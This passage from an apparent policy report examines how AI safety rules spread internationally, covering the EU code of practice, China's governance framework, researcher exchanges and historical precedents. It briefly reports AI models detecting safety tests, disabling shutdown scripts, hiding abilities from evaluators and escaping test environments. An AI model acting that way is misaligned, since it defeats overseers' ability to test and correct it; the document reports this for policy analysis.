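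If safety rules are too expensive to follow, a small developer may leave the market that imposes them. It then has no reason to run the required tests, and its customers elsewhere get a less safe model than they would have under a cheaper rule.

### What open weights change

An open-weight developer can't effectively keep separate versions of a model for different markets. If it publishes a carefully tested model for Europe and a poorly tested one for everyone else, Europeans can download the poorly tested one. It must therefore either release one strict version everywhere or leave the European market.

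An open-weight developer also loses less revenue by leaving a market, because people who download its models pay it nothing. Tencent's licence for several of its Hunyuan models excludes the European Union, Britain and South Korea, which costs Tencent little and doesn't stop people there from downloading the files. A developer that sells access to its open-weight models through its own service has more to lose, so leaving becomes more expensive for Chinese laboratories as their foreign revenue grows.

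Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, if a developer has clearly excluded the European market, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it there counts as the model's provider and takes on the provider's obligations. That company may not know how the developer trained the model and may lack the staff to test it. Its sensible options are to choose another model or require the developer by contract to supply the evidence, so contracts matter more for open weights than for closed models.

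But if the developer does follow the strict rule, everyone who downloads the model benefits. A developer that removes dangerous material from the training data to satisfy a European regulator also removes it for users in countries without such a rule, at least until somebody trains the knowledge back in.

### How far European rules have spread in other industries

The legal scholar Anu Bradford, who named the Brussels effect in 2012, argues that it depends on five conditions. The regulator needs a large market, a willingness to set strict rules, and the skill and authority to enforce them. The rules must also apply to something that can't easily move away, such as sales to European consumers, and it must be hard or expensive for firms to make different versions for different markets.

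In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), written before the EU passed its AI Act, Siegmann and Anderljung expected parts of the law to affect products worldwide, especially the high-risk systems of large American companies, and some governments to copy it. They also argued that rules affecting an early stage of development would spread more, because a company that starts making separate versions early has to repeat every later step for each one. The EU has since postponed the duties for most high-risk systems, so that part of the forecast remains untested.

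The best measurements come from data protection. Peukert and colleagues (2022) followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018 until six months after. They found that websites cut their connections to outside technology companies, such as advertisers and trackers, including sites the law did not cover. But six months is a short period, and some of the sites outside the law's coverage may have changed because their suppliers did.

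Companies' promises to their users changed less. Frankenreiter (2022) examined the privacy policies of hundreds of American online services and found that many treated Europeans and Americans differently. The best-known companies differed in which of the formula's three choices they made. Microsoft extended the main GDPR rights to its customers worldwide. Facebook moved about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from its Irish terms of service to its American ones, which put them outside the GDPR. The *Los Angeles Times* and the *Chicago Tribune* blocked European readers.

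Chemical rules spread partly because factories share suppliers. When the EU restricted lead in electronics in 2006, manufacturers that sold worldwide had good reason to change their solder everywhere, since separate production lines would have been expensive and easy to mix up. Governments also copied European rules. South Korea's 2015 chemicals law closely resembles the EU's REACH regulation, which makes companies register the substances they sell. But much of the evidence is about laws and product specifications, and less is about whether people outside Europe were exposed to fewer dangerous substances.

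For decades, carmakers built cleaner cars for California, which had the strictest emission limits in the United States, and dirtier ones for most other states. As more states adopted California's limits, selling only the cleaner version became more attractive, because there were fewer places where a company could save money on a dirtier car. AI developers could face a similar incentive to sell one version if more governments ask for similar tests.

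Emission rules also spread by copying. India's current standard, in force since April 2020, closely follows the European one. Saikawa (2013) found that developing countries were more likely to adopt strict limits if they competed to export cars to places that had them. However, countries that copied the European limits also copied a weak test. The International Council on Clean Transportation reported in 2014 that modern diesel cars emitted on average about seven times the European limit for nitrogen oxides on the road. A year later, Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its cars contained software that detected the laboratory test and cut emissions only then. AI models can already detect some safety tests without being programmed to, so a government that copies another country's AI test should expect the same problem.

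### Who signed the EU code

The AI Act imposes safety duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, including open-weight ones. Developers can show that they meet these duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025. Developers who follow its safety chapter must adopt a safety framework, assess risks, protect model weights, and report on each model and on incidents.

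According to Kroet (2025), 26 companies were among the first to sign the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The encyclopedia entry of that name lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI as the American signatories. Canada's Cohere also signed, while xAI accepted only the safety chapter. Meta, Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed by January 2026. The first list included none of the leading developers in South Korea, Japan, India or the Gulf.

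A separate European code with a similar name, on labelling AI-generated content, has caused some confusion about China's position. About 190 organisations signed it in the summer of 2026, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* (2026). 虎嗅网 found no Chinese model developer on that list either, and the only Chinese signatory it mentions is the computer maker Lenovo. Labelling content has little to do with dangerous capabilities, so the list is weak evidence of how Chinese developers handle severe risks.

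Signing the EU code of practice has some practical benefits. The European Commission (2025) promised signatories less paperwork and said it would focus its enforcement on whether they follow the code. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, adds that signatories could also expect smaller fines. They discuss how to apply the code in a taskforce chaired by the Commission's AI Office.

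Developers that don't sign the code must still obey the Act if they offer a model in Europe, but they must prove compliance another way. Meta objected that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. According to 虎嗅网, Chinese developers that sign to win European customers may run into Chinese restrictions on sending advanced weights abroad, while those that stay out face more expensive compliance and lose their say in how the rules develop.

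### Signs that the code changed practice

The clearest signs of European rules' influence are in developers' safety frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as one of the severe risks in its Preparedness Framework, its safety framework at the time. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has four risk categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The EU code requires every signatory to assess these same four risks, which probably explains why OpenAI brought manipulation back. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework in September 2025, two months after the code appeared.

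OpenAI's framework also uses terms from two laws, "systemic risk" from the AI Act and "critical safety incident" from SB 53, a Californian law on frontier developers. METR (2025) had published a template showing how one framework could meet the requirements of both. The formula predicts a shared framework, since a company saves little by writing a separate one for each market. In July 2026, as enforcement approached, OpenAI also explained how its safety work matched the code, according to *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026).

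But a company can rename its headings without testing anything new. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had safety frameworks before the code existed, and the code drew on them. Some of what looks like European influence on American companies therefore began as American practice.

DeepSeek had not signed the code, but its risk policy of December 2026 covers almost the same four areas of risk, including harmful manipulation. DeepSeek may have looked at the code, but it took its red lines from a Chinese framework whose writers knew the foreign literature well, and the categories could have come from there too. The similarity suggests that developers increasingly agree on which risks to test for, whether or not trade is the reason.

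The code may have more effect inside companies, where outsiders can't easily see what happens. It requires developers to decide who oversees risk, who owns each risk, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance that the system functions. Developers must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets these duties and adds a detailed checklist. It appeared 15 months after the code, so until then signatories had to interpret one of the code's central requirements on their own.

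### Models withheld from Europe

Meta is the main example of a developer that withheld models. In 2024 it said it would not release its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, in the European Union because regulation there was too unpredictable. The licence for Llama 4, released in April 2025, still withheld rights to those models from people and companies based in the EU, though Europeans could use products that other companies had built with them. Meta's dispute was mostly over using Europeans' data for training.

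These decisions came before the code, and no clear case has emerged of a developer keeping a model out of Europe because of the code's safety chapter. In the best-known interruption of 2026, Anthropic switched off Fable 5 worldwide because of the American export-control order in June, not because of European law. 虎嗅网 reports that this pushed European companies towards Chinese open-weight models, which nobody can switch off from abroad. Lower prices were another reason to switch. Floxy, an Estonian company, cut its costs by about 92 per cent when it moved to a DeepSeek model. As European companies come to depend more on Chinese models, Chinese developers stand to lose more by ignoring European rules, but it also becomes harder for the Commission to restrict those models.

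### Enforcement since August 2026

On August 2, 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer can avoid these measures by staying out of the European market, so the Act is a borderline case of coercion.

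By late November, the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that formal investigations of both companies could begin that month. Both had signed the code, so signing doesn't protect a company from scrutiny. However, the companies may argue that the Commission has no authority over the incidents, because they took place during testing and the Act largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market.

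No fine had become public by early December. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) describes complaints in Brussels that enforcement is slow and short of resources, although the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said enforcement would continue. Regulatory capacity, one of Bradford's conditions, looks weak here. The first public inquiries also concern two American companies that had already promised to cooperate. A Chinese developer deciding whether to sign will probably pay more attention to what happens to companies that didn't.

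### China's own safety framework

China's main standards body for AI safety is the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, or TC260. It works under the guidance of the country's internet regulator and has published an AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. The framework is general guidance for the whole industry, unlike a developer's safety framework.

| Version | Date | Main additions |
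|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2024 | Divides risks into those inherent in the technology, those from its use, and indirect effects on society |
| 2.0 | September 2025 | Grades risks, covers open-source models, and gives more detailed measures for each stage from development to use |
| 3.0 | September 2026 | Adds detailed guidance on AI agents and on models that act outside human control |

Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares the framework's first version to a declaration and the second to an instruction manual. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that the second version covers the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as the Communist Party's usual concern with controlling information. Universities, research institutes and companies help write both versions, so the texts also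 show what Chinese experts currently agree on.

Much of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) would look familiar to a Western safety researcher. Drawing on industry reports, it describes models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities from evaluators, or broke out of a test environment and entered real computer systems to get a better score. It also warns that users can remove the safeguards from an open-source model and that the developer can't then repair every copy. Foreign developers and testers had already published reports of several such incidents, so their disclosures may have influenced Chinese guidance without any negotiation.

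The framework is not binding. Wen Yuheng, a Chinese law professor quoted in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), expects regulators to use it as a benchmark and companies to follow it to win users' trust. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a Chinese state radio report, an expert from a government research institute said the approach combines companies' own assessments with outside checks and spot checks by regulators. An official of the internet regulator's technical centre admitted in the same report that China still lacked regular professional testing for poisoned training data, hidden backdoors and weak guardrails. Foreign institutes could help with any of these.

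### Chinese standards abroad

Chinese rules have little direct influence on the leading American developers, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in mainland China. Chinese standards are more likely to influence them through other countries that buy both American and Chinese AI.

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai, could become one path to getting safety standards adopted. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil and Serbia, signed its founding agreement in July 2026, but no major Western democracy did. *AI Under Heaven—01*, a newsletter from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reports that WAICO aims to help developing countries build their AI industries, support open-source work and share good governance practices. TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, names WAICO as a platform for bringing national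 rules and technical standards closer together.

ASPI analyst Alex Colville argues that China can set WAICO's agenda because the other members are much weaker in AI. He also describes an existing cooperation centre in Malaysia as a showcase for Chinese products and standards. If Indonesia or Brazil required a Chinese safety test, an American company would have to pass it to sell there. This has not happened yet, and most founding members joined for help with using AI. Graylin thinks China intends WAICO to set standards before the UN's AI talks produce anything binding, but that much of its programme would complement the UN's work. He suggests that other countries take part as observers and contribute to WAICO's testing standards. This would require little of them and would probably influence the standards more than a boycott would.

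### Recognising each other's test results

Chinese experts have repeatedly proposed mutual recognition, under which a test by an approved laboratory in one country also counts in another. AI Safety in China's *Special Edition* reports that a plan released at the 2025 Shanghai conference called for shared platforms for mutually recognised safety tests. *AI Safety in China #26* reports that TC260's new AI safety working group held its first meeting in March 2026 and that its chair, Zhou Bowen, called for exploring mutual recognition. Graylin also heard interest in the idea at the 2026 conference.

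Mutual recognition lowers *S*, a developer's cost of complying in the strict market. Suppose a Chinese company earns €25 million in Europe but would have to spend €30 million on tests to stay there. It would leave. If it could reuse domestic results for €20 million of those tests, its cost would fall to €10 million, and it would stay and follow the rule.

European and American regulators used to inspect many of the same drug factories separately. They spent several years examining each other's inspection systems, and since July 2019 each has generally relied on the other's inspections of factories that make medicines for people. Two AI institutes could take a similar approach, first running the same test on the same open-weight model and finding out why their scores differ. They could then watch each other test a new model, and only after that accept each other's results without repeating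 the tests.

The tester's independence would be a problem because Zhou also directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which both trains and tests models. Triolo and Graylin found little public evidence that the laboratory can demand access to other companies' models before release or that regulators act on its findings. A European regulator would want to know who pays the tester, whether it can publish a bad result, and what happens to a model that fails. CAICT's anonymous results would not be enough, because recognition requires knowing which model got which score.

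### Political requirements in safety standards

The most serious objection to trading in Chinese standards is that they mix protection from harm with censorship. HRIC (2026), a human rights organisation that works on China, cites a July 2026 study which found that Chinese technical standards for generative AI increasingly include political requirements. The standards treat departures from the Party's account of events as a safety risk. When HRIC asked Kimi K3 what happened in China on June 4, 1989, the model suggested changing the subject, though it answered a question about Donald Trump in detail. A foreign government that accepted a Chinese certificate of "safety" might be approving this behaviour along with good protection against bioweapons.

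The formula suggests that companies will usually apply such requirements to closed products only inside China. Censorship annoys customers elsewhere, so *E* is high and companies prefer two versions. Apple has approval to launch its AI features in China with Alibaba's Qwen model, and it has no reason to apply the same censorship to iPhones in Canada. With open weights, everyone gets the same file, including whatever the developer trained into it for the domestic regulator. Users can sometimes undo this. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided.

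Limits on political speech can also spread without any standard. HRIC describes a study in which Meta's Oversight Board tested ten leading models, some from outside China. The models refused 34 per cent of requests for political criticism involving restrictive countries, compared with 14 per cent for more permissive ones. Training data may be part of the reason, so keeping Chinese standards out would not fully solve the problem.

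China is not the only one accused of mixing politics with AI safety, and each side can find passages in the other's documents that have more to do with politics than with dangerous models. The US administration accused the European Commission of forcing American companies to sign the European code, and the Chinese standards committee TC260 lists foreign export controls as a threat to AI safety.

Recognising particular tests is more practical than recognising whole standards. A European regulator could accept a Chinese laboratory's result on how often a model helps with a cyberattack and ignore its result on political content. The two sides would have to publish which tests they recognise, so that no company could present a narrow result as general approval. The European code already allows something similar, since xAI could sign only the safety chapter.

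## Moving people: training, fellowships and researchers who return home

A foreign customer can insist on a hacking test, but somebody at the developer has to know how to run it and what to do about a bad score. Often the easiest way to get that knowledge is to hire someone who already has it. An engineer who has spent a year on a good safety team can tell when a low score only means that the testers did a poor job. The engineer has also seen colleagues delay a launch over a test result, considers this normal, and knows whom to call for help. This experience changes a developer's practice only once the engineer has enough authority to act on it. The Chinese scientists who trained at American nuclear laboratories had that authority because they went home to set up their country's safeguards.

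### Four ways to learn from another country

Study abroad is the most common way to move people between countries. Doctoral students learn how to do research, but universities don't release frontier models, so a student may never see how a release decision is made. The benefit also comes late. *China AI Atlas*, by Tech Buzz China and China Research Collective, uses the profiles of conference authors to follow Chinese researchers, and estimates that those who return from abroad do so after seven to ten years.

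People who return home after working for a foreign developer have seen how a company tests a model and argues about whether to release it. But there are fewer of them, and their next employer may want them mainly for their skill at building models.

A short fellowship lasts from a few weeks to a year. The organisers can choose the subject, and a fellow on leave from a developer has a job to return to. But a three-month fellowship may pass without a serious incident to learn from.

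In remote mentoring, an experienced engineer talks regularly by video with someone at a foreign developer. It costs little, needs no visa and can continue through several model releases. But the mentor sees only what the developer is willing to show on a screen.

### Where AI researchers train and work

The best figures cover researchers who publish at NeurIPS, the largest AI conference. The Economist took a random sample of 600 papers from the December 2025 conference, with almost 4,000 authors, and traced where those authors had studied and worked. It followed the method that MacroPolo, a think tank, had used for the 2019 and 2022 conferences.

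| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29% | nearly half | half |
| Working in China | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 42% | 32% |
| Of those with a first degree from China, stayed there | about a third | 58% | 68% |
| Of Chinese authors with a foreign graduate degree, returned | 12% | – | 28% |

Data from the conference probably overstate China's share, because Chinese academics often need papers there to win promotion, while many of the best American researchers work at companies that publish little. Still, a growing majority of Chinese researchers never leave the country, and those who do are more likely than before to return.

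Most Chinese AI researchers who settled in the United States earlier have stayed. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) tracked 100 Chinese researchers who were at American institutions in 2019. By 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were in other countries. Of the ten who moved to Chinese institutions, two founded companies, two took leading positions at large technology companies and five became professors at top universities. Returning seems to bring authority quickly, although ten people are a very small sample.

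The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one American had made the opposite journey. Few Americans can therefore bring home first-hand knowledge of how Chinese developers work. The Economist counts 2,152 top researchers in China, but only 244 in South Korea, 157 in Singapore, 76 in Japan, and 28 each in India and the United Arab Emirates.

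None of these counts separates safety researchers from the rest, so they can't show how many people in safety posts at Chinese, Korean, Indian or Gulf developers have trained or worked abroad. Individual examples are easier to find. Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, earned his doctorate in Colorado and spent more than a decade at IBM. The Abu Dhabi university behind the K2-V2 model hired Eric Xing, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, as its president. To start a proper count, researchers could look up where the contributors named in developers' technical reports have studied and worked.

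Foreign training doesn't guarantee an interest in safety. Yang Zhilin earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and returned to China in 2023 to found Moonshot. The company still released Kimi K2.5 without a safety evaluation. Yang was a student in the late 2010s, when universities hardly ever tested language models for dangerous capabilities, so he had little of this practice to take home.

Many Chinese developers also employ few returnees. According to The Economist, none of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 had a foreign degree. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* goes further, arguing that people who never left the country are building China's frontier AI. That is an exaggeration, given Yang's career, but a programme that relies on returnees would probably miss DeepSeek. Fellowships and mentoring could still reach its staff.

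### Directors who returned to Chinese company boards

The strongest evidence that returnees change how companies behave comes from the boards of Chinese companies. In the late 1990s, Chinese provinces began offering tax breaks, housing and grants to distinguished emigrants who came back. Guangdong started in 1999, Beijing in 2000 and Shanghai in 2005. *The Brain Gain of Corporate Boards* (Giannetti, Liao and Yu, 2014) uses these differences in timing to estimate the effect of returnees. It draws on the biographies of 32,823 directors at 1,667 listed companies between 1999 and 2009, and compares companies in provinces that had adopted such a policy with similar companies elsewhere, many of them in provinces that adopted one later.

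The estimated effects are very large. A rise of one standard deviation in the share of directors with foreign experience moved the median company to just above the 80th percentile for market value relative to book value, and to the 69th for productivity. A simple comparison that ignores the policies gives an effect on market value only about one-sixteenth as large. Giannetti and colleagues attribute the gap to the policies attracting the most talented emigrants. But they concede that they cannot rule out other changes affecting these companies at the same time, so the true effect may well be smaller.

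These are measures of performance, and the study did not cover accidents or product safety. The closest result to safety is that companies manipulated their reported profits less after returnees joined the board. This effect was stronger if a director had been in a country that protects investors well, such as the United States. Companies whose directors had been in countries known for good management, such as Germany or Sweden, tended to run more efficiently. People apparently bring back what their host country was good at, although the evidence for this is only a correlation. A visitor who spends six months at an American developer improving a model's coding will probably learn little about how the company decides on releases.

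Chinese directors with foreign experience also did more for companies than foreign directors did, which is a reason for AI safety programs to train local people instead of sending advisers. Most of the new directors were independent directors, who lived nearby and had their main job elsewhere. A returned professor might influence an AI developer in the same way, for example as an outside expert invited by DeepSeek's ethics committee.

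The study provides weaker evidence on how long people need to spend abroad. Foreign study leading to a degree had a larger effect than foreign study in general, which included short visits and training courses, but the difference was statistically significant only for productivity.

### The science centres for Soviet weapons scientists

After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments worried that its unpaid weapons scientists would go to work for Iran or North Korea. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, and a similar centre opened in Ukraine. The centres paid scientists about $20 a day for civilian research. Because these programmes aimed to affect safety, they are a closer comparison than the company boards.

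Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed about 600 physicists, chemists and biologists at 20 Russian institutes in the winter of 2002–03. The Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* reports that 12 per cent of those who had received Western grants would consider working in Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea, compared with 25 per cent of those who had not. Ball and Gerber's paper of the same title adds that grants from Russian sources made no such difference.

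This evidence is encouraging but much weaker than it looks, because scientists who won Western grants may already have been more interested in working with the West. Answering a survey is also very different from deciding to move to North Korea. The programme that ran the Moscow centre paid for the survey. Russia's atomic energy ministry also kept the survey's researchers out of its institutes, where many of the most worrying scientists worked.

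The same survey included questions about whether scientists are responsible for how others use their work. *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment* (Gerber and Ball, 2008) found that younger scientists felt less responsible than older ones, and that grants had inconsistent effects. The grants may therefore have made dangerous jobs less attractive without changing what scientists believed. If so, the benefit could disappear when the money stops. Scientists in management posts felt more responsible than others, so promotion may change scientists' attitudes as well as give them more power.

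A better-designed study, *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2017), measured the effect of grants on scientists' output. Shortly after the end of the Soviet Union, the financier George Soros gave grants to more than 28,000 Soviet scientists, using a formula to decide who was eligible. Ganguli compared scientists just above and just below the cut-off and found that the grants more than doubled recipients' publications and led many to stay in science. This is good causal evidence that help from abroad raises scientific output, but the study did not measure safety.

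### Visas and travel permits

Moving people between the United States and China became much harder in 2025 and 2026. Phoenix TV's *中国学生留美困局* (2026) describes the changes on the American side. In May 2025 the State Department stopped scheduling new interviews for student and exchange visas. It resumed scheduling in June but began checking all applicants' social media accounts. In December it extended the checks to applicants for H-1B visas, which American companies use to hire foreign engineers.

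In July 2026 the US government replaced open-ended stays for students and exchange visitors with fixed ones (The Express Tribune, 2026, *US to tighten visa rules for foreign students, exchange visitors and journalists*). The limit for students is four years (Chen, 2026, *China hints at retaliation after US tightens student and journalist visa rules*), but an American doctorate usually takes longer. Universities have also become more cautious. The Economist reports that Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document its researchers' ties to China. Immigration lawyers and activists say that the government has also stepped up its targeting of Chinese scientists already in the country (Seth, 2026, *‘China Initiative 2.0’*).

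Since early 2026, China has limited foreign travel by leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. In September it extended the controls to the families of certain executives, whose spouses and children now need permission for even a short trip, according to InternetUA's summary of a Bloomberg report (2026). *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that China also introduced exit bans that month for people it considers a danger to its industrial or technological security. Researchers abroad who are thinking of returning to China now have to consider whether they could leave again.

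An analyst in Singapore, quoted in *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), expects elite researchers to keep moving while students and mid-career engineers move less. "What stops moving is the tacit layer," he said. American rules mostly stop people before they have any authority, but the Chinese controls also restrict elite researchers who already have it, so even his forecast is too optimistic.

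In early 2026, Anthropic's fellowship for safety researchers required applicants to already have permission to work in the United States, Britain or Canada, which ruled out most people employed by developers in Beijing, Seoul or Bangalore. Even a visa may not be enough, because the American order of June 2026 cut off Anthropic's own foreign employees from two of the company's models. Safety programmes in Singapore avoid the American visa rules, but Chinese participants may still need Beijing's approval.

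### The same people carry capability home

The main objection to training foreign researchers is that they learn to build better models and take that knowledge to a rival. Yang's career is an obvious example. KrASIA reports that another prominent researcher, Yao Shunyu, moved from OpenAI to Tencent. Evidence from other fields also supports the objection, since Giannetti and Ganguli both found large gains in performance but didn't measure safety.

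Help can also go to the wrong people. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007), an audit for the US Congress, examined a sister programme to the science centres. The programme was meant to stop existing weapons experts from spreading their knowledge, but more than half of the roughly 6,450 scientists it had paid claimed no experience with weapons. Officials at ten Russian and Ukrainian institutes where such experts worked said the money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists.

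Most researchers who go to the United States stay there. Sheehan and Zhuang's figures suggest that America gained far more capability from these researchers than it lost, and turning them away would leave all of them working for its rivals. This is a good argument for admitting foreign researchers, but it does little to support relying on them to improve safety practice in their home countries, because those who never return don't change practice there.

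A better reply is that foreign training now adds little to China's capability. China can build DeepSeek's R1 with researchers who have no foreign degrees, so it doesn't need fellowships to learn how to train models, but experience of running a large safety team is still scarce there. The reply is weaker for India or the Gulf, where a returning expert might add a lot to a developer's capability. But those developers are further from the frontier, so the extra capability is less dangerous.

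Knowledge also flows to the host country. In another study, Ganguli found that after Russian scientists moved to the United States, other researchers cited their Soviet-era papers more often than similar papers by scientists who stayed. An American laboratory hosting a Chinese safety engineer could likewise learn how Chinese developers test their models.

Organisers can reduce the risk by admitting people who already work on safety and by keeping them away from training methods and unreleased models. They can't remove it, because fellows will still see how the host organises its research, as the Chinese nuclear scientists did, and could later move to a capability team. The risk is easiest to justify when fellows could have learned at home what the programme teaches them about capabilities.

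### The cost of a useful fellow

Suppose a charity runs a three-month fellowship in Singapore for people from Asian developers and universities. It wants fellows who will later be able to change a developer's practice, meaning that they work on safety there and have a real say over tests or releases. It could admit doctoral students or people who already work on safety at a developer. The figures in the table are assumptions.

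| | Doctoral students | Safety staff on leave |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per fellow, including mentors and computing | $50,000 | $80,000 |
| Chance of working at a frontier developer at home five years later | 20% | 80% |
| Chance of working on safety, if so | 50% | 75% |
| Chance of having a real say, if so | 10% | 40% |
| Overall chance | 1% | 24% |
| Cost per person in a position to change practice | $5 million | about $330,000 |

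A place for a staff member costs more than one for a student, but the cost per person who ends up with a real say is about one-fifteenth as much, because staff have already taken most of the steps to get there. This ratio depends heavily on the guesses. If three times as many students eventually got a real say, which is possible given how late many researchers return, the cost for each of them would fall to about $1.7 million.

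Many of the staff would have reached the same position without the fellowship, so the charity is mainly paying for the knowledge they bring to it. If one in three does something differently because of that knowledge, each change in practice costs about $1 million. Travel controls could raise this cost further. If Beijing refuses to let the most senior candidates travel and the chance of having real influence falls from 40 to 20 per cent, the cost doubles.

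Remote mentoring might cost $10,000 per person, one-eighth as much as a place for someone on leave, so it would be better value unless it was less than one-eighth as likely to change what the person does. It could be that ineffective for teaching a skill that depends on watching people respond to an alarm, but probably not for teaching someone to design a test or interpret a score. A sensible programme would bring people together for two weeks, if their governments allow it, and continue by video until each fellow's employer has released its next model.

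The charity should also check for itself where its fellows end up. The American programme that GAO audited relied on its partners to report how many jobs it had created. It claimed 350 jobs at one Russian institute, but officials there told the auditors that only 160 people had worked, most of them part-time.

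## Scientific exchange and expert dialogue

Sharing research findings doesn't require the visas and travel permits that fellowships do. A scientist in Beijing can read a British report on deceptive AI models the day it comes out, and a two-day conference needs much less paperwork than a year at a foreign laboratory. Reading and talking rarely teach anyone how to run a safety team, but they can change what experts believe about a risk, and some of those experts advise governments or run companies.

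### How experts change a government's mind

The political scientist Peter Haas called a group of such experts an epistemic community. In a 1992 article he described it as a network of professionals who are recognised authorities on a subject that matters for policy. Its members share some values, an explanation of the problem's causes, standards for judging evidence, and a policy they want governments to adopt. Members in different countries therefore give their governments similar advice. Haas expected them to have the most influence when a problem is new and technical and governments don't yet know what is in their interest. He expected that influence to last if members got jobs in ministries.

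Haas's best-known case is pollution in the Mediterranean. From 1975 the UN Environment Programme paid laboratories around the sea to measure it, which gave local marine scientists equipment and data, and gave ministers a reason to listen to them. Algeria at first saw pollution control as a threat to its industry. Haas credits its scientists with changing its position after they gained influence in the government. It's hard to rule out that the government gave scientists more influence because it had already started to care about pollution.

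Emanuel Adler, another political scientist, used the same idea to explain nuclear arms control. In the late 1950s, American scientists and strategists worked out why missile defences could make both superpowers less safe. If one side can shoot down most incoming missiles, the other must fear that it could not retaliate after a surprise attack. It therefore builds more missiles, and the first side then needs more defences. Adler argues that these experts first convinced their own government and then helped spread the argument to Moscow.

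Some of that dialogue took place at the Pugwash conferences, named after the Canadian village that hosted the first one in July 1957. Twenty-two scientists attended from ten countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China. At a Pugwash meeting in India in early 1964, two Americans, Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann, presented the case against missile defence. The Soviet leadership took years to accept that case. At a summit in June 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still insisted that defence was moral and only attack was immoral. Five years later, the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each to two defended sites.

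Soviet leaders had other reasons to sign the treaty. Their own defences around Moscow worked poorly, and they did not want to race the United States, which was richer and had just decided to build its own system. The scientists probably supplied the argument for the treaty more than the motive. They could do so because some Soviet participants had access to the leadership. Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet group for years, was a vice-president of the Academy of Sciences. A meeting of equally able scientists without such access would have achieved much less. Even with it, fifteen years passed between the first conference and the treaty.

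### Asilomar and the rules for genetic engineering

In July 1974 the American biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, such as putting genes from tumour viruses into bacteria. They worried that the bacteria might escape and infect people. Seven months later, in February 1975, about 140 people, including scientists from Britain, Japan and the Soviet Union, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how the work could resume.

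The scientists at the Asilomar conference agreed to match the precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. These included physical precautions, such as safety cabinets and controlled airflow, and biological ones, which meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this into detailed guidelines in June 1976. Britain set up an advisory group to review experiments the same year, and by 1979 West Germany and Japan had guidelines too. No treaty required any of this. Scientists who had been at Asilomar, or knew people who had, helped to write the national rules.

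Laboratories changed their practices. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama spent more than a year breeding a weakened strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli*, and researchers used it even though it was hard to grow. Universities built containment rooms and appointed biosafety committees. When a team in San Francisco cloned the rat insulin gene in 1977 using a piece of DNA that NIH had not yet certified, it destroyed the clones and repeated the work with an approved one. NIH relaxed the rules from 1979, as experiments failed to find the feared dangers.

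An important reason for this obedience was that NIH funded much of American biology and could withdraw its grants. In the United States, a voluntary agreement among scientists therefore quickly became a condition of employment for many of them. The precautions were also specific enough that a biologist could look up an experiment and see which kind of room it needed.

The Asilomar agreement had no effect on people who worked in secret. The Soviet Union had signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, but while its scientists were discussing safety in California, its government was building up Biopreparat, a huge hidden weapons programme that later used genetic engineering to make germs more dangerous. The Americans got no warning of the programme from their contact with the Soviet scientists.

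### The Tianjin guidelines

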